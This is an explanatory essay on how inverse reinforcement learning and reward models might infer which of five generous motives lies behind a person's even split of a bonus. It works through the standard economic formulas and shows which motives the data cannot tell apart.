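# Inferring why people are generous: other-regarding motives in inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling

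## Five reasons for one generous act, and how a machine guesses among them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. An IRL program searches for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, under which a person's recorded choices make sense. Reward modelling has a similar aim but starts from people's judgments about which of two options is better, and developers use it to train AI assistants. Generous behavior is hard to interpret with either method because people give money away for different reasons that often lead to the same gift. Economists and psychologists have spent decades on experiments that try to distinguish those reasons.

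Suppose Mara has a bonus of 100 to divide between herself and her colleague Jon, and she gives him 50. The rest of the team can see the split. Jon helped Mara last month, and the team's custom is to share equally. Mara's software assistant records how she handles money and will soon make some of these decisions for her. Its record includes the even split but not why she chose it.

### Why Mara gave Jon 50

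Mara's reason could be any of five other-regarding motives. These are reasons for acting that concern other people's outcomes, their conduct, their opinion of her, or rules she shares with them.

She may care about Jon. Altruism means placing positive value on another person's outcome for its own sake. Altruism leads to an even split if Mara values Jon's gain about as much as her own and each extra unit of money matters less to them the more they each have.

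Another possible reason is inequity aversion, the dislike of a gap in either direction between one's own outcome and another's. Mara would be uneasy with 80 for herself and 20 for Jon, and also with the reverse, because only 50 each leaves no gap.

Mara may be returning Jon's kindness. Reciprocity means being kind to people who have been kind, or who we believe mean to be kind, and unkind to people who are unkind. Because this motive depends on what Mara believes Jon intended, she might feel she owed him less if she learned that he had helped only because their manager ordered him to.

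Mara may also be generous because the team is watching. Under social-image concern, she cares what an audience will infer about her character from her act, and a colleague who keeps 90 out of 100 in front of everyone looks greedy. Finally, she may be generous because it is the custom. Under norm compliance, she follows a shared rule for the situation because it is the rule, whatever she feels about Jon or about unequal pay.

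Researchers understand some of these motives better than others. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews three decades of economic experiments and covers altruism, inequity aversion, reciprocity and social image at length, but lists the relationship between social norms and social preferences among the open questions. The five motives may well overlap in a real person. For example, someone who has lived for years with a custom of equal sharing could come to dislike unequal splits everywhere. There are also motives beyond these five. Mara might expect Jon to return the favor next quarter, which is self-interest, or she might want to think of herself as generous, which can motivate her even when nobody is watching.

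Mara's motive makes no difference to the split already on record, but it matters when the assistant has to act for her in a situation where one of the original conditions is missing. If nobody else will ever learn how she divides a second bonus, she has no reason to share it if she gave Jon 50 for the sake of her image, though she still does under the other four motives. If the next bonus involves a new colleague who has never done anything for her, she has no reason to reciprocate. If she moves to a team where whoever earns a bonus keeps it, she no longer has a sharing norm to follow. The firm might also offer Jon an extra 30 at no cost to Mara if she agrees, leaving him with 80 and her with 50. She would agree if she cares about Jon, but would have a reason to refuse if she dislikes unequal outcomes.

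An assistant makes a misattribution when it credits her behavior to a motive other than the one that produced it.

### The laboratory version

Mara's decision is close to a standard experiment, the dictator game, in which one person divides money between themselves and a recipient. The recipient cannot refuse the offer or retaliate, so a purely selfish dictator gives nothing. Dictators in experiments give around 20 percent on average, according to Fehr and Charness, which makes Mara's 50 generous by laboratory standards. The game is so common that *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) drew on more than a hundred experiments published over 25 years.

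Experimenters usually have people play it once and anonymously. Fehr and Charness explain that this rules out two motives people may have for sharing in daily life, expecting something back and protecting a reputation. They also warn that such experiments may lose important aspects of social relations. Mara's office has the features these experiments remove, including a past with Jon, an audience and a local rule.

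Taking all that out still doesn't isolate a single motive. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) points out that in a dictator game with a fixed sum, giving to the other person is the same act as reducing the gap between the two. Each unit that moves from Mara to Jon raises his payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, until the split is even. A dictator who wants Jon to have more and one who wants less inequality will therefore both give, and the experimenter cannot tell from the amount which motive the dictator has.

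### From choices to a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or outcome, and the modeller assumes that the actor tries to make this number large. Economists call much the same thing a utility function. The modeller decides what the reward function depends on. For Mara, it could depend only on the two amounts of money, or also on whether anyone is watching and what Jon did last month.

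IRL also needs an assumption about how reward produces behavior. The obvious one, that people always choose the option with the highest reward, breaks down on real data, since one lapse would be enough to rule out a reward function that was otherwise right. So most current methods assume noisy choice, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. The usual formula, the softmax, gives the probability of choosing option a as

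P(a) = exp(r(a)/σ) / Σ exp(r(b)/σ),

where the sum runs over all available options b, r is the reward function and σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero the person almost always picks the best option, and when it is very large the choice is close to random. Where a choice has later consequences, the program replaces r(a) with the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, usually with less weight on the distant future.

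Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately and interpret it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. In the economic models, the person always chooses her best option, but her behavior looks random because the observer can't see some of her reasons. Much of IRL treats the behavior itself as random. The economists' interpretation is useful in Mara's case because it allows for "noise" that includes motives the modeller forgot to write down.

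Suppose Mara can only split evenly or keep everything, and σ is 1. One candidate reward function gives the even split 2 points more than keeping everything, and a selfish candidate gives it 2 points less. The even split is 88 percent likely under the first candidate and 12 percent likely under the second, so one even split favors the first by about 7.4 to 1. After five even splits, the ratio passes 22,000 to 1. IRL programs make the same comparison across large families of candidates. Some find the candidate that makes the whole record of choices most likely, and Bayesian versions keep a probability for every candidate and update it after each choice.

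This works at scale. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, developers used Google Maps data to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travelers weigh traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

A reward model takes a different kind of data. It is a function trained on people's comparisons of options to score new options. A person sees two options, A and B (two answers from an assistant, for instance), and says which is better. The standard assumption about these judgments is

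P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))),

which is the softmax with two options and σ equal to 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. A lead of 1 point gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the preferences that people expressed come out as probable as possible, and developers then use the scores to train or steer the assistant.

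The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 points to every option changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether the 10 points are there. This is harmless for a single choice. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in tasks that can end early, two reward functions that differ by a constant can produce identical preference probabilities yet make different behavior optimal. For example, an extra point for every step can make it worthwhile to prolong the task.

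### Rewards that the record cannot separate

Mara's assistant has a similar problem with the five motives. Five even splits were enough to dismiss the selfish candidate, but a modeller can write a reward function for each of the five motives that puts the even split 2 points ahead in Mara's office. Each function then makes her choice 88 percent likely, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them stays at 1 to 1 however many even splits the assistant sees.

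Such explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same behavior in every situation the data cover. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. Mara's motive is not identifiable from splits with Jon in front of this team and under this custom, however many are recorded. It might be identifiable from a record that also contained private splits and splits with strangers.

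Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, face the same difficulty with agents that act together over many steps. In their model, an agent's reward includes other agents' rewards multiplied by an altruism weight, which can be negative for an agent that wants to do harm. They note that the same behavior could come from a desire to help, harm or manipulate, so they observe agents in more than one group.

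The choice of candidates can also cause misattribution. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a utility function that has a term for inequality but no separate term for altruism. If it is fitted to the choices of someone who cares about others, that concern is counted as aversion to inequality, and the estimate overstates how averse she is. The estimate can be stable, so collecting more of the same choices would not expose the mistake.

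### When a wrong motive does no harm

For many purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. If the assistant only has to predict what Mara will do with the next public bonus she shares with Jon, all five motives lead to the same prediction, and it doesn't need to infer any motive. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of how often a person chooses each action can always be used as a reward function. This function reproduces the observed behavior perfectly but contains no information about why the person acts that way.

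Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that a program needs a person's true intentions if it is meant to understand her motivations, but not if it only imitates her. They also prove that, for two standard models of noisy choice, every reward function that fits unlimited data ranks all courses of action in the same order as the true one. The proof assumes that people choose as the model says and that the program uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it.

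Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in general, ambiguity is harmless for a given use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use. The five motives meet this condition for predicting Mara's next public split with Jon, but not for dividing a bonus in private.

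The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate show that if actions have even slightly different consequences, some of the reward functions that fitted the old data equally well are as far apart in the new environment as their measure allows. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, so it doesn't mean that a learned reward will usually fail. Assuming that Mara has one of five motives already rules out most of the troublesome candidates. Removing an audience is also a different kind of change from the one in their theorem. But the same reasoning applies, because explanations that agreed in the old situation need not agree in the new one.

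Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant, then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by imitation failed completely. A second method, designed to separate the ant's goal from the mechanics of its body, produced a reward from which the ant could learn a new crawling gait. Economists also estimate preferences to predict behaviour under new conditions. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so economists could not predict from past sales alone what buyers would do under a much lower tax. They first had to estimate what the buyers wanted.

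Once Mara asks her assistant to divide a bonus that nobody else will see, it is in the same position as the economists. How well it serves her then depends on whether it can tell the five motives apart, and on what it would have to observe to do so. It also depends on how much a wrong guess would harm Mara, Jon or anyone else whose money it handles.

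## Writing each motive down as a reward function

Between 1990 and 2013 economists published a formula for each of the five motives, and an IRL program can use these formulas as candidate reward functions. The formulas differ in how much information they need beyond the two amounts of money. Below, x and y are the amounts Mara and Jon end up with, and g is her gift. When she divides the bonus, x = 100 − g and y = g.

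### Altruism and warm glow

The simplest altruistic reward is x + wy, where w is the altruism weight. It values every unit of money equally, however much Jon already has, so Mara gives nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1. A gift in between requires a curved formula. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, use a standard one from consumer theory:

U = (a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

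The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on Mara's own money. The number ρ, which is at most 1, sets how willing she is to accept a loss for one person in exchange for a gain for the other. At ρ = 1, she cares only about the weighted total. As ρ falls, she cares more about whichever of them has less, and in the limit her reward is the smaller of the two payoffs.

As ρ approaches 0, the formula ranks divisions the same way as a·ln(x) + (1 − a)·ln(y). With equal weights, Mara maximizes ln(x) + ln(y). Giving Jon one more unit lowers the first term by about 1/x and raises the second by about 1/y, so she keeps giving until x equals y, at 50. If she weighted Jon's term a quarter as heavily as her own, she would give 20, which is about the average in dictator games.

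Neither a nor ρ measures generosity on its own. One group of Andreoni and Miller's subjects, who leaned towards equal payoffs, had an a of 0.654 and a ρ of −0.350, which implies a gift of about 38 out of 100. Another group, who leaned towards the largest total payoff, had an a of 0.576 and a ρ of 0.669. This implies a gift of about 28, even though their lower a means they put more weight on the other person.

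Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, keep the formula linear but let the weight change with the situation:

U = (1 − w)·x + w·y

Here w has one value when Mara is ahead of Jon and another when she is behind, and it drops by a fixed amount if Jon has misbehaved. If w is above one half when she is ahead and below one half when she is behind, she again gives 50. The drop for misbehavior depends on how Jon has behaved, which the two payoffs don't include.

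Mara may also enjoy the giving itself, which economists call warm glow. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) includes it in a model of charitable donations. The donor's utility is U(x, G, g), where x is what she keeps, G is the total the charity receives from everybody and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about x and G, and someone who gives only for the warm glow cares about x and g. Most donors presumably care about all three.

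If Jon takes the place of the charity and starts with nothing, his total equals Mara's gift. The reward functions ln(x) + ln(y) and ln(x) + ln(g) are then the same, and Mara gives 50 under either. The two differ if the firm takes 30 out of Mara's bonus and pays it to Jon directly. An altruistic Mara, who now has 70 to Jon's 30, gives him another 20, leaving each with 50. If she is motivated by warm glow and cares about her own giving, she keeps 35 and gives 35, so Jon ends with 65. The firm's payment therefore reduces her gift by the full 30 in the altruistic case, but by only 15 in the warm-glow case. Andreoni's mixed model also predicts partial displacement, which he considers more consistent with the evidence on donations.

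Warm glow may depend on what else the giver could have done. Evren and Minardi (2011) model it as a preference for having selfish options available, even when the person doesn't plan to take them. If the firm had imposed the even split, Mara and Jon would have received the same amounts, but under this model Mara would have felt no warm glow.

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, subtract a penalty for each kind of gap. For two people the formula is

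U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much Mara dislikes having less than Jon, and β how much she dislikes having more. Later writers often call α envy and β guilt. Each max term equals the gap in one direction and is zero otherwise, so only one penalty applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, since a person with a β of 1 would throw money away to reduce her lead. They put no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would pay 1 dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from the other person.

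They also assume that α is at least as large as β. Stanley and colleagues estimated that β was larger than α for their participants, who minded being ahead more than being behind.

Suppose Mara's guilt is 0.6. Keeping everything gives her 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40 points. Each unit she gives costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 1.2, so she gains 0.2 per unit until she reaches 50 points at the even split. If she gives more than that, she loses money and also ends up with less than the recipient. With guilt of 0.4, she would lose 0.2 for every unit she gave, so she would keep everything.

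The formula therefore predicts that she gives either half or nothing, except when β is exactly 0.5, where she is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half. Fehr and Schmidt concede that dictator games refute this, because many people give something in between. They propose making the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the gap, the same sort of curvature that the reward function for altruism required.

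Inequity aversion is also closely related to the formula of Charness and Rabin. While Mara is ahead, x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy, so guilt of 0.6 is the same as a weight of 0.6 on Jon's payoff. The two motives differ when she is behind, because envy then makes the weight on Jon's payoff negative.

The formula uses only payoffs, but the modeller has to decide whose payoffs to include. For larger groups, Fehr and Schmidt average the penalties over everyone the person compares herself with. Suppose Mara compares herself with Jon and three other colleagues who received no bonus. Each unit she gives Jon narrows her gap with him by 2 and with each of the others by 1. The average over the four colleagues is 5/4 = 1.25, which is worth 0.75 to her with guilt of 0.6. The unit costs her 1, so she keeps the whole bonus. With the same guilt, she would give Jon 50 if she compared herself only with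 him.

Fehr and Schmidt don't claim that α and β measure only a dislike of unequal payoffs. The two parameters may also reflect reciprocity, because people usually infer good or bad intentions from whether an act leads to a fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that responders tolerate a low offer more readily when a random device made it, which suggests that α and β change when nobody is responsible for the outcome.

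### Reciprocity

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts by measuring kindness. Mara's kindness to Jon is

f = (what Jon gets − his equitable payoff) / (his highest payoff − his lowest payoff)

The highest and lowest payoffs are the most and least Mara could have given him, holding fixed what she believes he is doing. The equitable payoff is halfway between his best and worst payoffs among the efficient options, those where neither person could get more without the other getting less. Kindness is positive when she gives him more than the equitable payoff and negative when she gives him less.

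Her utility is then

U = x + f̃·(1 + f)

where f̃ is how kind she believes Jon is being to her. If f̃ is positive, she gains from being kind in return, and if it is negative, she gains from being unkind. The 1 in the bracket means that bad treatment leaves her worse off even after she has taken her revenge.

To work out f̃, Mara needs a belief about what Jon is doing and a belief about what he expects her to do, because his expectation determines what he thinks his act will give her. She also has to know what else he could have done. If their manager ordered Jon to help and he had no alternative, his highest and lowest possible contributions are the same, and Rabin sets his kindness to zero.

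A fixed altruism weight cannot replace this. Rabin's example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. With his payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 4, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the other's by 5. A player with a fixed weight cooperates with a cooperator only if the weight is at least one half, but she would then also cooperate with a defector, which requires a weight of only one fifth. Rabin thinks real people often cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect when they expect defection.

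But his formula fits Mara's bonus badly. Jon could receive anything from 0 to 100, so his equitable payoff is 50 and her kindness is (g − 50)/100. An even split is neither kind nor unkind. Because every further unit has the same effect on her utility, she gives everything or nothing. If each unit of money counted as 1 point, she would give nothing, because f̃ never exceeds one half and so reciprocity can add at most half a point as her gift rises from 0 to 100. Rabin wanted material interests to outweigh reciprocity when the stakes are large, but he did not specify the units of money, so a program fitting his formula to bonuses would have to estimate an exchange rate between money and kindness.

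Jon helped Mara first, but Rabin's theory leaves out the order of moves. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) extends it to games in which people take turns. Mara's reward becomes x + Y·κ·λ, where κ is her kindness to Jon, λ is the kindness she believes he has shown her, and Y is her sensitivity to reciprocity. She now updates her beliefs as the game proceeds. This matters because, as Fehr and Schmidt had noted, Rabin's theory allows the second player in a sequential prisoner's dilemma to cooperate even with a defector, which people almost never do. Economists still disagree about how to measure kindness. *Modelling Kindness* (2018) favours Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition over Rabin's but corrects a flaw in it.

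For a program that reads Mara's records, a simpler version is more practical:

U = ln(x) + h·ln(y)

Here h is 1 if Jon helped Mara by choice and 0 otherwise. Since he did help, she gives 50, and without his help she would keep everything. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* similarly uses a single number for a person's emotional state, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment. The simplification leaves out Mara's beliefs about what Jon expected. It also assumes that kindness makes people markedly more generous, but Charness and Rabin found little evidence of this in their experiments and clearer evidence that people withdraw generosity from those who behave selfishly.

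The relevant history may also involve other people. *Pay It Forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2025) tested a model in which someone who receives a gift may become kinder to a stranger. If this is true of Mara, her generosity to Jon could depend on what a third colleague did for her.

### Social image

In models of social image, the reward contains another person's inference. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, consider somebody who chooses how much of a good deed to do. In slightly simplified notation, her utility is

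U = (v + m·p)·a − C(a) + μ₁·E(v | a, p) − μ₂·E(m | a, p)

Here a is the amount of the good deed, C(a) is its cost to her, and p is any payment she receives per unit. Her private character consists of v, how much she values doing good, and m, how much she values money. E(v | a, p) and E(m | a, p) are the audience's estimates of v and m after seeing what she did and what she was paid. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ measure how much she wants to look public-spirited and how much she wants to avoid looking greedy, and they grow with the visibility of the act. The estimates depend on p because an audience that knows about the payment could also explain the good deed by the money, which is how a payment can make people do less good.

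Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, modelled concern for image in the dictator game. The dictator values money, fairness and image. The audience can't see how much the dictator cares about fairness, so it guesses from the gift. People who care about fairness to quite different degrees may then all give exactly half, since giving slightly less would make them look much less fair.

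Suppose Mara cares only about money and what the team thinks of her. The team's estimate of her fairness rises linearly from 0 if she gives nothing to 1 if she gives 50, and stays at 1 for larger gifts. Her reward is x + k·(estimate), where x is the amount she keeps and k is the weight she puts on the team's estimate. With k = 60, her reward is 100 if she keeps everything and 50 + 60 = 110 if she splits evenly. She gives 50 whenever k is above 50. Without an audience, k is 0 and she keeps everything.

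This calculation treats the team's estimate as fixed, but in both original models the estimate has to agree with how people behave. If the team learned that their colleagues share only to look good, they would infer less about Mara's fairness from an even split, and she would have less reason to make one. Her image term can therefore change even when her own preferences stay the same.

### Norm compliance

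Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, use a shorter formula:

U(a) = V(π(a)) + γ·N(a)

Here a is the act, π(a) is the money it leaves her, and V is the value she puts on that money. N(a) is how appropriate people in her group jointly consider the act, on a scale from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. The weight γ is how much she cares about doing the appropriate thing. Jon's payoff doesn't appear in the function.

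Suppose Mara's team rates keeping everything at −1 and an even split at 1, with ratings rising steadily in between and staying at 1 for larger gifts. If V is the amount of money she keeps and γ is 30, keeping everything is worth 100 − 30 = 70 and the even split is worth 50 + 30 = 80. The even split is the best choice whenever γ is above 25. On a team with the opposite custom, the ratings would change but γ would stay the same.

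### What the state has to contain

With these numbers, all five rewards are highest for a gift of 50. The table compares that gift with a smaller and a larger one, using an envy value of 0.6 for the inequity-averse Mara. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Motive | Reward | Gift of 20 | Gift of 50 | Gift of 60 | Needed besides the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | ln(x) + ln(y) | 7.38 | 7.82 | 7.78 | Nothing |
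| Inequity aversion | Guilt 0.6, envy 0.6 | 44 | 50 | 28 | Whom Mara compares herself with |
| Reciprocity | ln(x) + h·ln(y), with h = 1 | 7.38 | 7.82 | 7.78 | Whether Jon helped by choice |
| Social image | x + 60·(team's estimate) | 104 | 110 | 100 | Who is watching and what they infer |
| Norm compliance | x + 30·(rating) | 74 | 80 | 70 | The rule and its ratings |

The state is the description of the situation that a reward function takes as input. For altruism and inequity aversion, the state can consist of the final payoffs once the comparison group is fixed. Stanley and colleagues call such preferences outcome-based and say that intentions, reputation and norms belong to the process and context of an interaction. Warm glow also belongs to process and context, because it depends on who gave.

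A reward defined only on outcomes cannot represent motives that depend on context. Suppose Mara splits a sum of 100 evenly in public but keeps all of it in private, because she cares about her image. The possible payoffs are the same both times. Her public choice requires (50, 50) to score higher than (100, 0) and her private choice requires the reverse, so no function of the two payoffs can account for both.

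An IRL program that assumes noisy choices would still return a reward function. If Mara shares 88 percent of the time in public and 12 percent in private, and the data contain equally many public and private choices, the best-fitting outcome-only reward gives the two options equal scores. The program then predicts an even chance of sharing in both situations and treats her very regular behavior as noise.

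For reciprocity, Rabin proves a stronger result, that even a complete list of everybody's actions does not determine a player's preferences. In his example, two people choose between opera and boxing, and both prefer going together to going alone. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose boxing. If he thinks she expects him at boxing too, her choice looks like ordinary coordination and he prefers to join her. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, she seems to be making her own evening worse to spoil his, and when the stakes are small he would rather go to the opera. Her action is the same in both cases, but his preference reverses with what he thinks she believes. Rabin notes another economist's proposal to handle this in ordinary game theory by treating beliefs as part of what players choose. The equivalent for IRL is to add beliefs to the state.

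Some of these additions are easy to obtain. Mara's assistant could learn from a mailing list who will see the split. Old messages could show that Jon helped her, but they might not show whether he had a choice. The assistant could ask the team to rate different divisions of a bonus. Mara's beliefs about what Jon expects probably aren't written down, so the assistant would have to ask her or infer them together with her motive.

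Even for altruism and inequity aversion, payoffs may not be enough to define the reward, because the weights can depend on the situation. Fehr and Schmidt think a person is probably more or less averse to inequity with a friend than with a stranger in a business deal. Andreoni and Miller suggest writing utility as a function of the two payoffs and the situation's attributes, such as anonymity or how the experimenter describes the decision. They left it to later research whether preferences shift with these attributes in a regular way. If they don't, the modeller needs a separate reward function for each situation and cannot predict choices in a new one.

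### Following a norm without maximizing a reward

All the formulas so far assume that Mara compares options and picks one with a high score. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) instead suggests modelling a person as if she had a large language model in her brain. A language model continues a text with words that are likely given what came before. In this account, the brain similarly produces a likely continuation of the situation so far, a process called predictive pattern completion. Mara has a bonus, a colleague and a team where people share, and the likely continuation is that she shares, without needing to calculate what sharing is worth to her.

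In Leibo and colleagues' theory, appropriateness is whatever guides people by prescribing some actions and ruling out others. It depends on context, is often arbitrary, works automatically and changes over time. People support it with sanctions, which in this theory include any expression of approval or disapproval. Conventions are patterns that people repeat because of precedent. A behavior is a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it across a large group of strangers, so the habit of one small team would count only as a convention with a narrow scope. Some norms are explicit rules, while others, such as how close to stand to someone when talking, are hard to put into words. People may not know why they follow these implicit norms, so Mara's explanation of an even split could be wrong.

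If this is right, γ·N(a) doesn't describe anything that goes on in Mara's head. An economist could reply that it doesn't have to, because pattern completion still makes some acts more likely than others and, as Rawat and Rust observed, the logarithm of these probabilities always works as a reward function. Leibo and colleagues can't easily object, since they say that a theory can only be judged by its usefulness and that they aren't describing what humans "really are".

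The reply works for predicting choices in situations like those on record, but it is weaker when the stakes change. In Krupka and Weber's formula, Mara trades appropriateness against money. With γ at 30 and the same ratings, she would split any bonus below 120 evenly and keep any bonus above it. Someone who shares because that is what one does on this team might split 1,000 just as readily. Mara's choices about small bonuses cannot show which description is correct. The reply is also weaker when the norm changes or when Mara meets a situation nobody has rated. In pattern completion, she would then draw on whatever precedents seem similar to her, and a table of old ratings contains no measure of similarity.

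The reply fails altogether when an assistant treats the norm term as something Mara wants more of. Suppose it plans her whole year by adding up her rewards. Each appropriate split earns γ·N = 30 points, so the assistant could ask the firm to pay her bonus of 100 in ten installments of 10. She would end up with the same money but earn 300 points instead of 30, because she would obey the rule ten times. As with reward models, the assistant can't tell from her choices whether a constant has been added to every rating. If the scale ran from −2 to 0 instead, with an even split at 0, the installments would gain her nothing.

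## Finding out which motives the data cannot separate

Before fitting any of these reward functions to Mara's record, a modeller can check which of them the record could separate. The check requires only Mara's options, not her choices, so the modeller can do it before Mara makes any decisions.

### Dividing a fixed sum

When Mara splits 100 with Jon, each unit she gives him also narrows the gap between them until the split is even. If she has a linear altruism weight of w, each unit she gives changes her reward by w − 1. If she is inequity-averse instead, with guilt of b, each unit changes her reward by 2b − 1, since the gap narrows by 2. The two changes are equal when w is twice b. For example, an altruist with a weight of 0.6 and an inequity-averse person with guilt of 0.3 both lose 0.4 points per unit given, so the softmax formula assigns each gift up to 50 the same probability for both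 of them.

A thousand more splits would give a more precise estimate of the 0.4 but wouldn't show whether it comes from altruism or inequity aversion. Gifts above 50 would help, because the inequity-averse person then loses at least 1 point per unit while the altruist still loses 0.4. But such gifts would almost never occur, because both people lose points on every unit they give.

Changing the terms is easier. Suppose the firm adds to Mara's gifts, so that Jon receives m units for each unit she gives. The altruist's reward now changes by 0.6m − 1 per unit and the inequity-averse person's by 0.3(1 + m) − 1. If the firm adds 10 percent, the changes are −0.34 and −0.37. With σ at 1 and Mara deciding about one unit at a time, a program would typically need about 27,000 decisions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right motive. If the firm triples her gifts, the changes are 0.8 and 0.2,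 and about 70 decisions are enough.

More data from choices with a 10 percent top-up would eventually resolve the ambiguity, but more data from plain splits would not. This is why Fehr and Charness say that researchers need to see people choose at many different rates of exchange between their own money and somebody else's.

### Two people with the same reward function

Varying the rate separates a pure altruist from someone who only dislikes inequality. It does not show how much of each motive there is in a person who has both. To see why, put all the linear terms into one reward function:

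U = V·own + W·other − a·max(other − own, 0) − b·max(own − other, 0)

V is the weight on the person's own money, W is the altruism weight, a is envy and b is guilt. For any number c, replacing (V, W, a, b) with (V + c, W − c, a − c, b + c) leaves the reward U the same for every pair of payoffs. The new weights on money add c·(own − other) to U. If the person is ahead, the guilt penalty rises by the same amount, which cancels the addition. If she is behind, the envy penalty falls by c·(other − own), which also cancels it.

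Suppose Mara's weights are (1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and another colleague, Nadia, has weights (1.3, 0, 0.2, 0.4), obtained from Mara's by the same replacement with c = 0.3. With 6 for herself and 2 for the other person, Mara's reward is 6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 6.2 and Nadia's is 7.8 − 1.6 = 6.2. With 2 for herself and 6 for the other person, Mara's is 2 + 1.8 − 2 = 1.8 and Nadia's is 2.6 − 0.8 = 1.8. Mara has an altruism weight of 0.3 and Nadia has none, but we cannot tell them apart from any choice between two-person allocations.

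| What she can choose | Change in her reward | Mara | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the other person 1 unit while ahead | W − V + 2b | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Let the firm pay the other person 1 unit while she is ahead | W + b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Let the firm pay the other person 1 unit while she is behind | W − a | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Accept 1 unit for each of them | V + W | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The same kind of table can test any dataset with any linear reward. The modeller writes down how each decision depends on the weights, then looks for a change in the weights that leaves every line unchanged. If such a change exists, no amount of such data will determine the weights. Here the last line is twice the second minus the first, so the four choices give only three independent measurements of four weights (the matrix of coefficients has rank 3). For nonlinear rewards, the modeller can compare the probabilities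 that two candidate rewards assign to every option in the dataset.

An ambiguity this test reveals may be acceptable. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) acknowledges that its design cannot distinguish spite from inequity aversion, or a concern for efficiency from self-interest. The experiment was meant to separate social preferences from moral ones, so it did not need to identify which social preference people had.

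The data do determine some things about Mara. The sum a + b is 0.6 for both women, and it measures how differently they treat the other person when ahead and when behind. If neither penalty can be negative, Mara's altruism weight must lie between −0.2 and 0.4. Someone who gives up money to help a person who is already richer must have a positive W − a, so her altruism weight is positive unless her envy is negative.

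But we cannot tell from the data whether envy or guilt is larger. Mara has more envy than guilt, while Nadia has more guilt than envy. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that envy is at least as large as guilt, and Stanley and colleagues estimated that guilt was larger. Such comparisons depend on how the model treats altruism. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi in which the average for dictator experiments amounts to envy of 0.27 and guilt of 0.39, with no separate term for altruism. A person with those values would behave exactly like someone who has an altruism weight of 0.06 and dislikes gaps in both directions equally, at 0.33.

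### What breaks the tie

The usual solution is to fix a parameter. Fehr and Schmidt's formula sets V to 1 and W to 0, which leaves one value each for envy and guilt. This assumes that Mara has no altruism weight, and a good fit is not evidence for that assumption, since the formula fits equally well with W at 0.3. Setting only V to 1 is not enough if the program also estimates the noise, because dividing Nadia's weights and σ by 1.3 gives her a V of 1 without changing any of her choice probabilities.

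Some assumptions of this kind can at least be tested. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) presents a model that rules out altruistic and inequity-averse rankings by construction. This restriction makes one of the model's functions identifiable and implies that the most selfish option in any menu is also the most popular. The paper finds that this holds in two of three menus from an earlier experiment. The third, a choice between (5, 5) and (10, 0), is a borderline case.

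Curvature can also separate the two motives. If Mara's altruism depends on the logarithm of Jon's payoff and her dislike of inequality depends on the gap in money, a change in one no longer exactly offsets a change in the other. But if her own money and the gap are also measured in logarithms, the motives become inseparable again. If the modeller allows any shape and writes the reward as f(own) + g(other) + h(own − other), adding c·own to f, −c·other to g and −c·(own − other) to h leaves the reward unchanged. The modeller can learn from the data how curved each term is, but can fix the altruism weight only by assuming something about the terms' shape.

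Decisions involving three people do not necessarily settle the matter. Engelmann (2012), in *How not to extend models of inequality aversion*, shows that adding a concern for the total payoff to a model like Fehr and Schmidt's is equivalent to a simpler change that needs no extra parameter. The two changes differ only when researchers combine games with different numbers of players, and he finds the resulting predictions implausible.

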